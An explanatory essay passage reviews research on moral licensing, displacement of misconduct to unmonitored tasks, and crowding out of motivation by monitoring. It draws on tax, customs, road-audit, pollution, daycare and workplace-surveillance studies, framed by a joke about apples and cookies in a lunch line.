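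The audit is strong evidence against the literature as a whole, but some of its experiments had little to do with a person's own good behaviour. In one, the researchers varied whether lottery money came from a state agency or a casino. A failure there is weak evidence about how a child behaves after turning down an apple. The audit also left out every experiment that the team could not run online, so it did not test what happens when someone does a good deed in front of another person.

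### Licensing in front of an observer

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, published in July 2025 by Amanda Rotella and three colleagues, argued that the move to online research had hidden a real licensing effect. They thought licensing was mostly about reputation. Earning a good name takes more effort than keeping one, so a person who has just impressed somebody can relax a little.

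Observers do seem to grant this kind of licence. In 2010, Effron and Monin found that people judged a misdeed less harshly when the wrongdoer had already done a good deed, if the misdeed was ambiguous or in a different area of life. When the misdeed was plain and in the same area as the good deed, people still condemned it as hypocrisy.

Rotella's team collected 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 people. Two coders sorted the experiments by how closely participants were observed. They counted participants as unobserved if they were alone in a room or online, partly observed if they sat near others in a laboratory or classroom, and explicitly observed if they gave their answers directly to an experimenter. The team could not classify 35 of the experiments.

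| Observation | Average *g* | *g* after correcting for publication bias | Bayes factor | Bayes factors under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Some or unclear | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.28 to 1.32 |
| Explicit | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 | 0.73 to 18.88 |

After correction, licensing remained only among people who were explicitly observed. The data from experiments with explicit observation were about nine times as likely if licensing occurs as if it doesn't. In-person experiments also showed more licensing than online ones, with effect sizes of 0.30 and 0.07 before correction.

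The abstract gives a corrected effect of −0.01 and a Bayes factor of 0.11 for unobserved people, while the detailed results give −0.02 and 0.36. Both Bayes factors favour no effect, but 0.36 does so only weakly.

The result for observed people is promising but fragile. It rests on 11 effects from 546 people, about 50 per effect. In studies that small, only a *d* of about 0.57 or more is statistically significant, so publishing mainly significant results could by itself produce an average near 0.65. The correction gave only weak evidence of such bias, but 11 effects are too few to test for it well. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and six analyses with other assumptions gave lower estimates, between 0.22 and 0.47.

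Experiments were not randomly assigned to have an observer, so those in which people respond to an experimenter in person may also use more vivid good deeds, different participants or different temptations. Rotella's team found that observation still mattered after they adjusted for publication status and for whether the experiment was online, but with 11 effects they could not rule out other differences between the experiments.

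There is also a reason to doubt that the effect is as large as 0.51. If people license because they have already secured a good reputation, the most a licence can do is cancel the benefit of being watched. They would then behave as they do in private, and not worse. In Bradley and colleagues' analysis, being watched improved behaviour by a *d* of only about 0.28 on average. Watching had more than twice that effect in the few studies with passive observers, so 0.51 is possible, but it would require unusually powerful observers. (The comparison is rough, because the two analyses cover different tasks.)

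The audit and the analysis of observed licensing are compatible. If licensing requires an audience, online replications should mostly fail, as they did. But they should also fail if licensing does not exist, so their failure is not evidence for the reputation account.

### Seen at the apples, unseen at the cookies

Explaining the joke as moral licensing requires something more specific than an audience. God watches the child hold back at the apples but, according to the child, is not watching the cookies, so the child has little reason to need a licence there to protect their reputation.

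Bénabou and Tirole's rule shows how licensing can work through reputation. A child leaves the extra cookies for others if *v* + *x* × *m* × *G* is greater than *c*. Suppose the child values leaving them at 0.5 (*v*), would give up 0.8 by doing so (*c*) and cares about reputation (*m* = 1). If the tray is visible (*x* = 1) and leaving the cookies improves the nun's opinion of the child by 0.4 (*G*), the total is 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so the child leaves them. Now suppose the nun already thinks well of the child because she saw the child take only one apple. Leaving the cookies might then improve her opinion by only 0.2. The total falls to 0.7, which is less than 0.8, so the child takes them.

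If nobody is watching the cookies, *x* is 0 and the nun's opinion doesn't affect the total, which is 0.5 whether or not the child held back at the apples. The child takes the cookies either way, so the earlier restraint did not license taking them.

A licence could still matter if the child thinks somebody might count the cookies later. It could also work through self-image, because the child knows what they did at both trays. But self-image should produce licensing among unobserved people in general, and the corrected average effect for them is about zero.

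Few experiments have varied who sees each act, and their results conflict. In 2014, Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when people performed both acts in public. If the first act was private, it led to more good behaviour. Greene and Low reported in the same year that remembering good deeds made people more willing to commit hypothetical misdeeds, but only if the misdeeds would be private. Nobody had necessarily seen the good deeds, however, and when Donnelly and colleagues tried to replicate one of Greene and Low's findings, the result was only marginally significant. Ferguson and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that presented the two acts to the same audience and studies that tried to make the audiences look unrelated.

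A direct test of whether licensing depends on reputation or self-image would randomly vary whether anyone sees the first act and whether anyone sees the second. Each of the four combinations would need one group that does something good and one that does something neutral. Licensing should appear only when the same observer sees both acts if it depends on reputation, but in all four combinations if it depends on self-image. To distinguish a licensing effect size of 0.5 in one combination from no effect in another, the experiment would need about 125 people in each of the eight groups. The total of 1,000 is nearly twice the number in all the experiments with explicit observation combined.

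### When one good act leads to another

Mullen and Monin reviewed research on why one good act sometimes leads to another. They concluded that much depends on how people think about the first act. Those who connect it with their values tend to stay consistent, while those who focus on what they have already achieved tend to relax, unless the second act would plainly threaten an identity they cherish. For example, a child who thinks, "I'm someone who leaves food for others," should be more likely to also leave some cookies than one who thinks, "I've done my bit."

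This theory is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Mullen and Monin noted that almost no study had found both significant consistency under one condition and significant licensing (or the reverse, making up for a bad act) under another. Studies typically found that two conditions differed from each other, without showing that both differed from a neutral group. Ferguson and colleagues later compared experiments that made people think about their identity or values with experiments that focused on what they had done. The averages, −0.06 and 0.04, differed in the predicted direction, but not significantly.

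The effort a good deed takes might also affect whether it leads to licensing. Under self-perception theory, people infer what they are like partly from what they do, and they learn more from a good deed that took effort than from an easy one. Ferguson and colleagues found that real good deeds led to slight consistency (−0.16) and hypothetical ones to slight licensing (0.17), but this difference disappeared when they controlled for other features of the studies, such as use of the foot-in-the-door technique.

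Culture may also affect licensing. An earlier meta-analysis found licensing in North America and western Europe but consistency in Southeast Asia. The Southeast Asian result came from only five studies, and Rotella's team pointed out that researchers in the same region often share methods, so differences in method may explain the apparent cultural difference.

### Speaking up at work

Experiments usually measure the second act within minutes of the first. *Speaking up, acting out* (2026) followed employees in several industries in Taiwan over a longer period to examine "ethical voice", or raising ethical concerns at work. Employees who spoke up tended to feel they had earned moral credit, and this feeling was linked to more unethical behaviour. The link was strongest among employees whose supervisors had expressed more gratitude and who felt less accountable for what they did.

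This is the closest research outside a laboratory to the situation in the joke. A grateful supervisor has seen the good act, and employees who feel less accountable may expect nobody to question the bad one. If speaking up caused the misconduct, a purely reputational account would have trouble explaining it, since people who expect no questions have little need to protect their reputation. The result would fit the idea that being thanked makes people feel better about themselves, and that they use this feeling as an excuse unless they have to answer for their actions.

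However, the researchers did not randomly assign employees to speak up or supervisors to thank them. Employees in badly run workplaces may have more to complain about and more opportunities to misbehave. Some may also speak up because they already plan to do something questionable, like the participants who collected credentials before turning down a Black candidate. A better test would randomly vary how supervisors respond to employees who raise concerns, then measure misconduct that those supervisors cannot see.

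## What happens to the things nobody checks

The nun's note could also lead children to take more cookies for reasons other than moral licensing. Economists have studied displacement from other causes among workers, taxpayers and smugglers. In some studies, displacement cancelled almost all the benefit of checking, and in others it did not happen.

### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked when an employer should reward people for the part of a job that is easy to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

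The critics' argument assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, since otherwise there would be none to lose. It also assumes that work on one task makes work on the other harder, for example because a teacher has only so many hours.

The same reasoning applies to the trays. Let *a* be how much a child holds back at the apples and *c* how much the child holds back at the cookies. Holding back costs the child

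(*a*² + *c*²)/2 + *k* × *a* × *c*

The squares mean that each extra bit of restraint is harder than the last. The number *k* is how much harder restraint at one tray becomes with each unit of restraint at the other. The child's own motivation makes a unit of restraint worth 1 at either tray, and the nun adds a reward of *r* per unit at the apples only. (A penalty for taking apples would work in the same way.) The child then chooses *a* and *c* to make this as large as possible:

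(1 + *r*) × *a* + *c* − (*a*² + *c*²)/2 − *k* × *a* × *c*

At each tray, the child holds back until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. This happens at the apples when *a* + *kc* = 1 + *r*, and at the cookies when *c* + *ka* = 1. Solving the two equations together gives

*a* = (1 + *r* − *k*)/(1 − *k*²) and *c* = (1 − *k* − *kr*)/(1 − *k*²)

| Link between the trays (*k*) | Apples, no reward | Cookies, no reward | Apples, reward of 0.5 | Cookies, reward of 0.5 |
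|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When *k* is 0.5, the reward doubles restraint at the apples and halves it at the cookies. Total restraint rises from 1.33 to 1.67, but the policy still does harm if a unit of restraint at the cookies is worth more than twice as much as one at the apples. In general, each unit gained at the apples reduces restraint at the cookies by *k* units, until the child stops holding back there.

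When *k* is 0, the reward has no effect on the cookies. When *k* is negative, restraint at one tray makes restraint at the other easier, perhaps because the child gets into the habit. A reward for restraint at one tray then improves both. Holmstrom and Milgrom made the same point about teaching. The case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones.

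At the other extreme, *k* is 1 and restraint is a single supply that the child can use at either tray. Any reward for restraint at the apple tray, however small, then leads the child to use all of it there. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured task is essential, an employer in this position should pay a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing a remodelling job on time, while commercial clients often do. Delays in remodelling are common and disruptive, but a homeowner who rewarded speed might get a quick, careless job, whereas commercial clients can specify and check the quality of the work. They acknowledged another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline.

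An employer can also split the tasks between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. That way, neither worker can neglect the hard-to-measure tasks to spend more time on the measured ones.

The basic model covers the substitution reading of the joke but not the inference reading. Suppose *k* is 0, but the child holds back at the cookies partly out of fear that somebody is watching. If the note on the apples makes this seem less likely, a unit of restraint at the cookies might be worth only 0.8 to the child, and *c* would fall from 1 to 0.8 without any effect from tiredness or hunger.

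### Another line on the tax form

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms that seemed to have under-reported their revenue to file corrected returns. It had compared their old tax returns with other records, such as what their customers reported buying.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that only 10–20% of the firms that were sent notices filed corrections. Some notices never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored them, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute. When the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found, firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. Of the firms that filed corrections, 36% matched the authority's figure exactly.

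However, firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, so an extra dollar of revenue added only about 4 cents to a firm's declared profit. The tax authority had records of some costs too, but it could not disprove the rest without an expensive audit.

The notices concerned past years, so the firms were changing only the numbers they reported, not how they had done business. Revenue and costs are substitutes here because a firm can lower its tax bill by understating revenue or overstating costs.

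Some of the added costs may have been real. Auditors looked for firms with suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, so a firm that was hiding sales had a reason to hide some purchases too. But firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. When the notice did not say how much the authority had found, firms also declared only 36 cents of each missing dollar, which suggests that many were still trying to declare as little as they could.

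### Another route through customs

Importers in the Philippines had to switch to a different method of avoiding duty, which took more work than filling in another line. In the late 1980s, the government hired private inspectors to examine goods from certain countries before they left for the Philippines. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split large shipments into small ones or declared false values. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

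Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries covered by the inspections with other imports. After May, shipments worth between $2,500 and $5,000 became rarer from the nine countries, while shipments worth between $500 and $2,500 became much more common. When the limit fell again in November, those smaller shipments became rarer too.

Some importers seem to have moved to export processing zones, where authorised manufacturers could bring in materials without paying duty or having them inspected. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. Compared with imports from other countries, the share of imports from the nine countries that arrived in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the share that went to the zones rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that the reform left total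 duty avoidance unchanged.

To use the zones, an importer needed a presence there or a partner who already had one. If that cost $10,000 a year, switching would make sense for an importer who would otherwise owe $50,000 in duties, but not for one who would owe $5,000. Yang therefore predicted more displacement for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, and the data supported this. The link with tariffs also suggests that importers were avoiding duty, since the tariff would not have mattered to those who only wanted to avoid inspection delays.

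Some of the displacement may have been legal. A manufacturer that had been splitting shipments might have moved its factory into a zone, where it could legally import its materials duty-free. The government would have lost the revenue either way, but it might have gained a law-abiding exporter.

### Jobs for relatives

Avoiding customs duty in a zone saves as much money as avoiding it any other way. Other forms of misconduct are poor replacements for the one that has become risky.

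*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that the government would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public disgrace.

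To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors also checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. The gap averaged 27.7% in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The estimated reduction was close to eight percentage points in most analyses, but in one it was only 4.8, which was not statistically significant.

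The auditors did not check who had worked on the road. Relatives of village government members were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. These differences are large, since only 30% of surveyed households had somebody working on the road.

*Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes the hiring of relatives as a shift to nepotism. Olken was more cautious, since officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job properly.

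Even if the 8-point rise was all nepotism, it probably offset only a small part of what the audits saved. About 30% of the households surveyed were related to a member of the village government. If those households were typical, the rise gave relatives about 8% of all the jobs. Materials made up roughly three-quarters of spending, so the wages for these jobs were around 2% of the cost of a road. That is much less than the fall in missing money, and the relatives presumably did some work in return.

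Even without the promise of an audit, officials avoided falsifying the figures that were easiest to check. Anyone can find out what gravel costs, but few people know how much of it is under a road. In villages that were not promised an audit, reported prices were accurate, and all of the missing money came from inflated quantities. An audit also did not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were things like missing receipts, which do not prove theft.

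Audits might also make other people less watchful. Olken had also sent out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures did not measurably reduce the amount missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that they did reduce it, but only in villages without an audit. They argue that villagers take less interest in checking officials when a credible auditor is already doing it. This result comes from a subgroup of an experiment that found little effect overall, so it needs a new test.

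### One day in six

Behaviour can also differ between monitored and unmonitored days. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures tiny airborne particles to decide whether each county meets national standards. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take readings only once every six days, and it publishes the dates a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite readings to measure particle pollution around 1,193 sites that monitored the air only on scheduled days. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap around sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared after a site closed, even though the official monitoring calendar continued.

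The gap was larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero when recent air had been clean. Large gaps were also more common in places with a lot of wood-product manufacturing, an industry that pollutes heavily but often runs below full capacity, which may make it easier to cut back for a day.

Most of the evidence suggests that factories were not saving their pollution for unmonitored days. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. So monitoring seems to have made the air cleaner one day in six without making it dirtier on the other five. Similarly, Volkswagen's engines ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

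The official readings were still misleading. If pollution is 7% higher on the five unmonitored days, readings from the sixth day will understate the true average by about 5.5%. That could be enough to keep a county's official average under the limit.

The penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties, so local governments have a reason to help keep readings low. When they expect bad air, many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. That is only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, too few to explain much of the gap in pollution, but it is direct evidence that officials paid attention to the monitoring schedule.

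A local government that runs its own air monitor can also turn it off, which improves the record without making the air cleaner on any day. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to stop working on days when officials had forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

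### Careful but late

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder tested whether checking one duty makes people neglect another. They hired 91 students in Germany to identify 780 euro coins by value and country. Students took the coins home in four boxes and agreed to return them the next day at a time they chose. They could therefore do careless work, come back late or steal coins.

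All the students could earn €20, and one group received it without any checks. The other two groups knew that Belot and Schröder would check one of the four boxes. Students in one of these groups lost €1 if the box contained more than ten mistakes, while students in the other lost €15 if it contained more than two.

| | No checks | Checks with a €1 penalty | Checks with a €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
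| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

Students whose work was checked made about a third fewer mistakes than students without checks when the penalty was large, and no fewer when it was small. With either penalty, they were about 35 percentage points more likely to be late than students without checks.

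Belot and Schröder concluded that students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late because that hurt them least. Making more mistakes could have cost them money, and stealing would have felt worse. The multitask model would explain the lateness if students had missed the appointment because they spent longer checking the coins carefully. But students facing the €1 penalty did not work more carefully or report spending longer on the task, and they were late about as often as those facing the €15 penalty. Licensing is also hard to apply, because these students had done nothing extra to feel virtuous about.

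Retaliation is plausible, but students with checks may have been annoyed about an extra trip instead of the distrust. They received part of their pay when they returned the coins and had to come back for the rest. The improvement in quality is also less certain than it looks, because a few very careless students made many of the mistakes, and a simple comparison of the averages, 10.2 and 6.9, would not be statistically significant. The groups were so small that the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting an increase in theft only if the share of thieves had risen from 10% to about 40%.

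*Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a laboratory experiment on lying, rules out some of these explanations. Participants reported two random draws at the same time and earned money based on their reports. The experimenters never punished lies about one draw. For the other, they varied whether they could see the true result and whether they penalized false reports. With stricter monitoring, people lied less about the monitored draw and significantly more about the unmonitored one.

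Reporting a draw honestly takes no time, so tiredness and lack of time cannot explain this. People may have wanted to make up for the money they could no longer get from the monitored draw. They may also have had a limit, as Mazar, Amir and Ariely's theory suggests, on how much they could lie and still think of themselves as honest, and reached that limit where lying was safe. Resentment may also have played a part.

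### Around the corner from the police

Police forces often concentrate on "hot spots", small areas with a lot of crime, such as a street corner or a block. Critics have long worried that this achieves nothing overall. If offenders responded to police as Ecuadorian firms responded to tax notices, putting more officers on one corner would just move crime to the next.

Braga and Weisburd (2020) describe a large review that found hot spots policing reduced crime in targeted places compared with places that received ordinary policing. The targeted policing did not push crime into the surrounding areas, where crime often fell too. The average effect across 40 tests of these surrounding areas was a small but statistically significant improvement. Criminologists call this nearby improvement a diffusion of benefits, a term that Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd introduced in 1994. Another review, *Spatial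 displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, notes that even when some crime moves, displacement is rarely total.

The spread likely has a few causes. Offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols stop, so they may think they're more likely to be caught for several blocks around. Officers also pass through nearby streets on their way to and from the hot spot. And many offences depend on a particular place, such as a bar where fights break out at closing time. If police prevent a fight there, the people involved are unlikely to look for one elsewhere.

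These studies could still miss some displacement. Most of them looked at the streets immediately around the hot spot, whereas a burglar could drive across town or turn to credit card fraud. Studies of policing in larger areas have also found that displacement is uncommon, but they too count crimes by place, so they would miss a switch from burglary to online fraud.

Olken expected a similar spread between Indonesian villages, because officials who heard that auditors were visiting a neighbouring village might worry that they would be next. He therefore promised audits to either all or none of the study villages in each subdistrict. If he had mixed audited and unaudited villages within a subdistrict, both might have become more honest, and comparing them would have understated the audits' effect.

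### Why misconduct moves in some cases and not in others

How far behaviour shifts to what nobody checks depends largely on whether the unchecked conduct serves the same purpose as the checked conduct. A firm that wants to pay less tax benefits as much from inventing a dollar of costs as from hiding a dollar of revenue, so Ecuador lost nearly all of the extra tax it might have gained. An Indonesian official gains less from a job for a cousin than from cash, and the shift there was smaller. A driver who leaves the car at home because of a pollution warning has no reason to drive twice as far the next day, which may be why pollution did not rise on unmonitored days.

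People's behaviour also depends on how clearly they can see where the checking stops. The Ecuadorian notices named revenue and sometimes gave the exact figure that would satisfy the authority. The Philippine government's exemption had a precise dollar limit, and the pollution calendar was public. The edge of a police patrol is much harder to find. Random inspections hide the edge completely, because any day or item might be checked. The Environmental Protection Agency chose a fixed calendar partly because a random one would have been harder to administer.

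A clear boundary between what is checked and what isn't does not always cause displacement. Everyone involved in controlling pollution could see which days would be monitored, and pollution differed between monitored and unmonitored days, but there was little sign that the unmonitored days had become worse. As with the trays, researchers need a comparison without the checks. Zou had one because some sites closed, and Yang had one because the inspections covered only some countries.

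The cost of switching to an export processing zone probably kept small smugglers out, but large ones had enough at stake to pay it. A check that stops most offenders may therefore still miss the few who do the most harm, and it would look more successful if judged by the number of offenders than by the amount of money involved.

The nun's note has most of the features that lead to displacement. The apples and cookies satisfy the same hunger, the trays are a few steps apart, and the note shows which one God is supposed to be watching. If a nun walked up and down the line instead, the children would be less sure where they could safely take extra, and some of their restraint at the apples might spread to the cookies.

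## How monitoring can weaken people's own reasons to behave well

Some children in a lunch line would take only one apple even if no nun were watching, because they want to leave enough for everybody else. That wish may weaken if they find being watched insulting, or start to think that making the apples last is the nun's job. This weakening is called crowding out, and unlike displacement, it can worsen the very behaviour being monitored. The harm can also continue after the monitoring stops.

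Suppose a second apple is worth 1 to a child whose own reasons for leaving it are worth 1.2, so the child leaves it. The nun's patrol then adds an expected penalty of 0.5 but cuts the child's own reasons to 0.8. The total is 1.3, so the child still leaves the apple and the patrol seems harmless. When the nun is away, only the 0.8 remains, and the child takes the apple. If the patrol had cut the child's own reasons to 0.4, the total would have been 0.9, and the child would have taken the apple even with the nun watching.

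Researchers have proposed three main ways monitoring can weaken people's own reasons to behave well. People may see control as a sign of distrust, they may leave responsibility for their conduct to the watcher, or they may come to believe that accepting a penalty entitles them to skip a duty.

### Control as a sign of distrust

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond when someone chooses to control them rather than trust them. Two strangers play a game once. The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give the principal, who starts with none and receives two points for every point given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either require a small minimum transfer or leave the agent free to give any amount, including nothing.

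An agent who cares only about points gives nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when one is imposed, so a principal who expects this should always impose the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum at 5, 10 or 20 points for different groups, and asked every agent how much they would give with and without it.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer when free | Average transfer with the minimum | Principals who imposed it |
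|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum transfer. The average transfer fell by half when the minimum was 5 but hardly changed when it was 20.

A low minimum can do more harm than a higher one because it offends generous people while getting little from selfish ones. Suppose four in ten agents would freely give nothing and the other six would give 40. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish agents give 10, which raises the average by 4 points. If it also annoys the generous agents into giving only 28, that lowers the average by 7.2 points, and the principal loses overall. With a minimum of 20, the selfish agents would raise the average by 8 points, so the principal would come out slightly ahead even if the generous agents reacted the same way.

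Agents seem to have cared about who imposed the minimum. They gave more when the experimenters set it at 10 than when a principal chose the same minimum, so having fewer options cannot explain the whole drop. Most agents who gave less under control said they saw the control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

### Repeating the control game

The drop in average transfers has been hard to reproduce. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, failed to replicate it with a minimum of 10. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 students. Some agents again gave less when the principal set a minimum, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from others. FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

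Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would feel in imaginary jobs with more or less control. The answers closely matched the original ones, even though behaviour in the game did not. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the harm from control clearly outweighed the benefit. People may therefore exaggerate their resentment when they have no money at stake, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask workers how they would respond to surveillance.

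Resentment also depends on how the control is introduced. In a later version of the game that included informal agreements, control no longer weakened motivation when the minimum applied to both players.

Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested the distrust explanation on people doing real tasks for pay. Workers who read about the employer's ethics code or its social responsibility cheated less than workers who did not. When the employer also told them it was monitoring their work, most of this benefit disappeared. The study found some evidence that the warning made workers feel less trusted. Monitoring seems to have undermined a moral appeal that worked without it, which is close to the textbook case of crowding out.

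Removing controls can also help. A German bakery chain stopped requiring two checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Staff considered the checklists slow and of little use. Sales rose in those stores and fewer store managers quit, with no measurable increase in workplace problems. The whole benefit came from stores where regional managers had predicted that dropping the checklists would help. Because staff had chosen the least useful checklists for removal, the result is weak evidence about the effect of dropping checks that catch real problems.

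### A fine for late parents

In 1998, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time, so a teacher had to wait with the child. They counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

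Lateness rose at the centres with the fine and settled at about twice its earlier level, but it did not rise at the other four. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents kept arriving late about as often as they had while it was in place.

Gneezy and Rustichini called their paper "A Fine Is a Price". Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher's kindness. Afterwards, the parent could feel like a customer buying extra childcare. The fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time.

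Becker's rule can describe this if it includes guilt, which a fine can reduce. Suppose staying a little longer at work is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting feels as bad as losing 25. The parent comes on time. If a fine of 10 cuts the guilt to 2, being late feels only as bad as losing 12, so the parent stays at work. A fine of 30 would make the parent come on time again. A small fine is therefore risky, like a small minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game, because it can weaken people's own motive without adding enough pressure to replace it.

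Lateness did not rise again when the fine ended, which suggests that by then the fine was deterring hardly anyone. On these numbers, lateness should have risen, because parents who valued the extra time at between 2 and 12 shekels would no longer have had a reason to hurry.

Another explanation does not involve guilt. Parents may not have known what a centre would do about repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would refuse to keep their child. The fine showed them that the response was mild, and they would have remembered this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini took this explanation seriously, and it resembles the inference reading of the cookies. A study of ten centres in one city cannot establish whether parents stopped feeling guilty or stopped being afraid. The experiment is still good evidence that a small penalty can backfire and that removing it may not repair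 the damage.

### Leaving responsibility to the watcher

Monitoring might also weaken people's conscience even when it doesn't offend them. A person who knows a supervisor is responsible for catching mistakes may feel less responsible for avoiding them. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that feeling less responsible can lead monitored employees to break more rules.

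Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022) describes research that began with a survey of over 100 US employees, some of whom worked under monitoring. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office supplies and deliberately work slowly. But employers may well install cameras because their staff steal, so this pattern could appear even if monitoring had no effect or reduced theft a little.

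Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with another 200 US employees, who completed a series of tasks and had an opportunity to cheat. The half who were told they would be under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others. In both studies, monitored people were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for any misconduct, and less likely to hold themselves responsible.

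Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully an administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Among monitored participants, those who felt fairly treated cheated less. The researchers suggest that people who consider an authority fair keep more of their sense of choosing for themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that telling people about surveillance does not always make them more honest, but much weaker evidence about ordinary workplaces. Participants did short tasks for a stranger and had no job to lose or colleagues to disappoint, so being caught had few of the consequences that make real monitoring a deterrent. Becker's rule would predict little benefit from monitoring when punishment is unlikely.

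The sample was also small. With about 100 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured *d* is at least about 0.28. The result for fairness is even less certain. If the researchers split both groups evenly between fair and unfair treatment, each of the four combinations had about 50 people. The difference between monitoring's effects under fair and unfair treatment would then have had to be a *d* of at least about 0.55 to be significant.

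The answers about responsibility are open to another reading as well. People who have just cheated have a reason to blame somebody else, so blaming the supervisor could be an excuse for cheating as easily as a cause of it. (Some readers may know this research as a Harvard study, which is how Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, described it. The researchers had written about it in *Harvard Business Review*, but none of them worked at Harvard.)

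### Electronic monitoring across many workplaces

Many other researchers have compared people working under electronic monitoring with people working without it. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, collected 73 samples with 17,512 people, covering everything from keystroke counts to location tracking. Some of the studies compared one type of monitoring with another. The rest, which included unmonitored people, gave these results:

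| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 21 |
| Performance on the task itself | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 26 |
| Performance overall | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 37 |
| Satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 | 11 |

The stress result is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.39 and was similar for every kind of monitoring that Ravid and colleagues could compare. The other effects varied widely between studies. Task performance was better under monitoring for safety or record-keeping (0.20) and no better under monitoring with no stated purpose (−0.05), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

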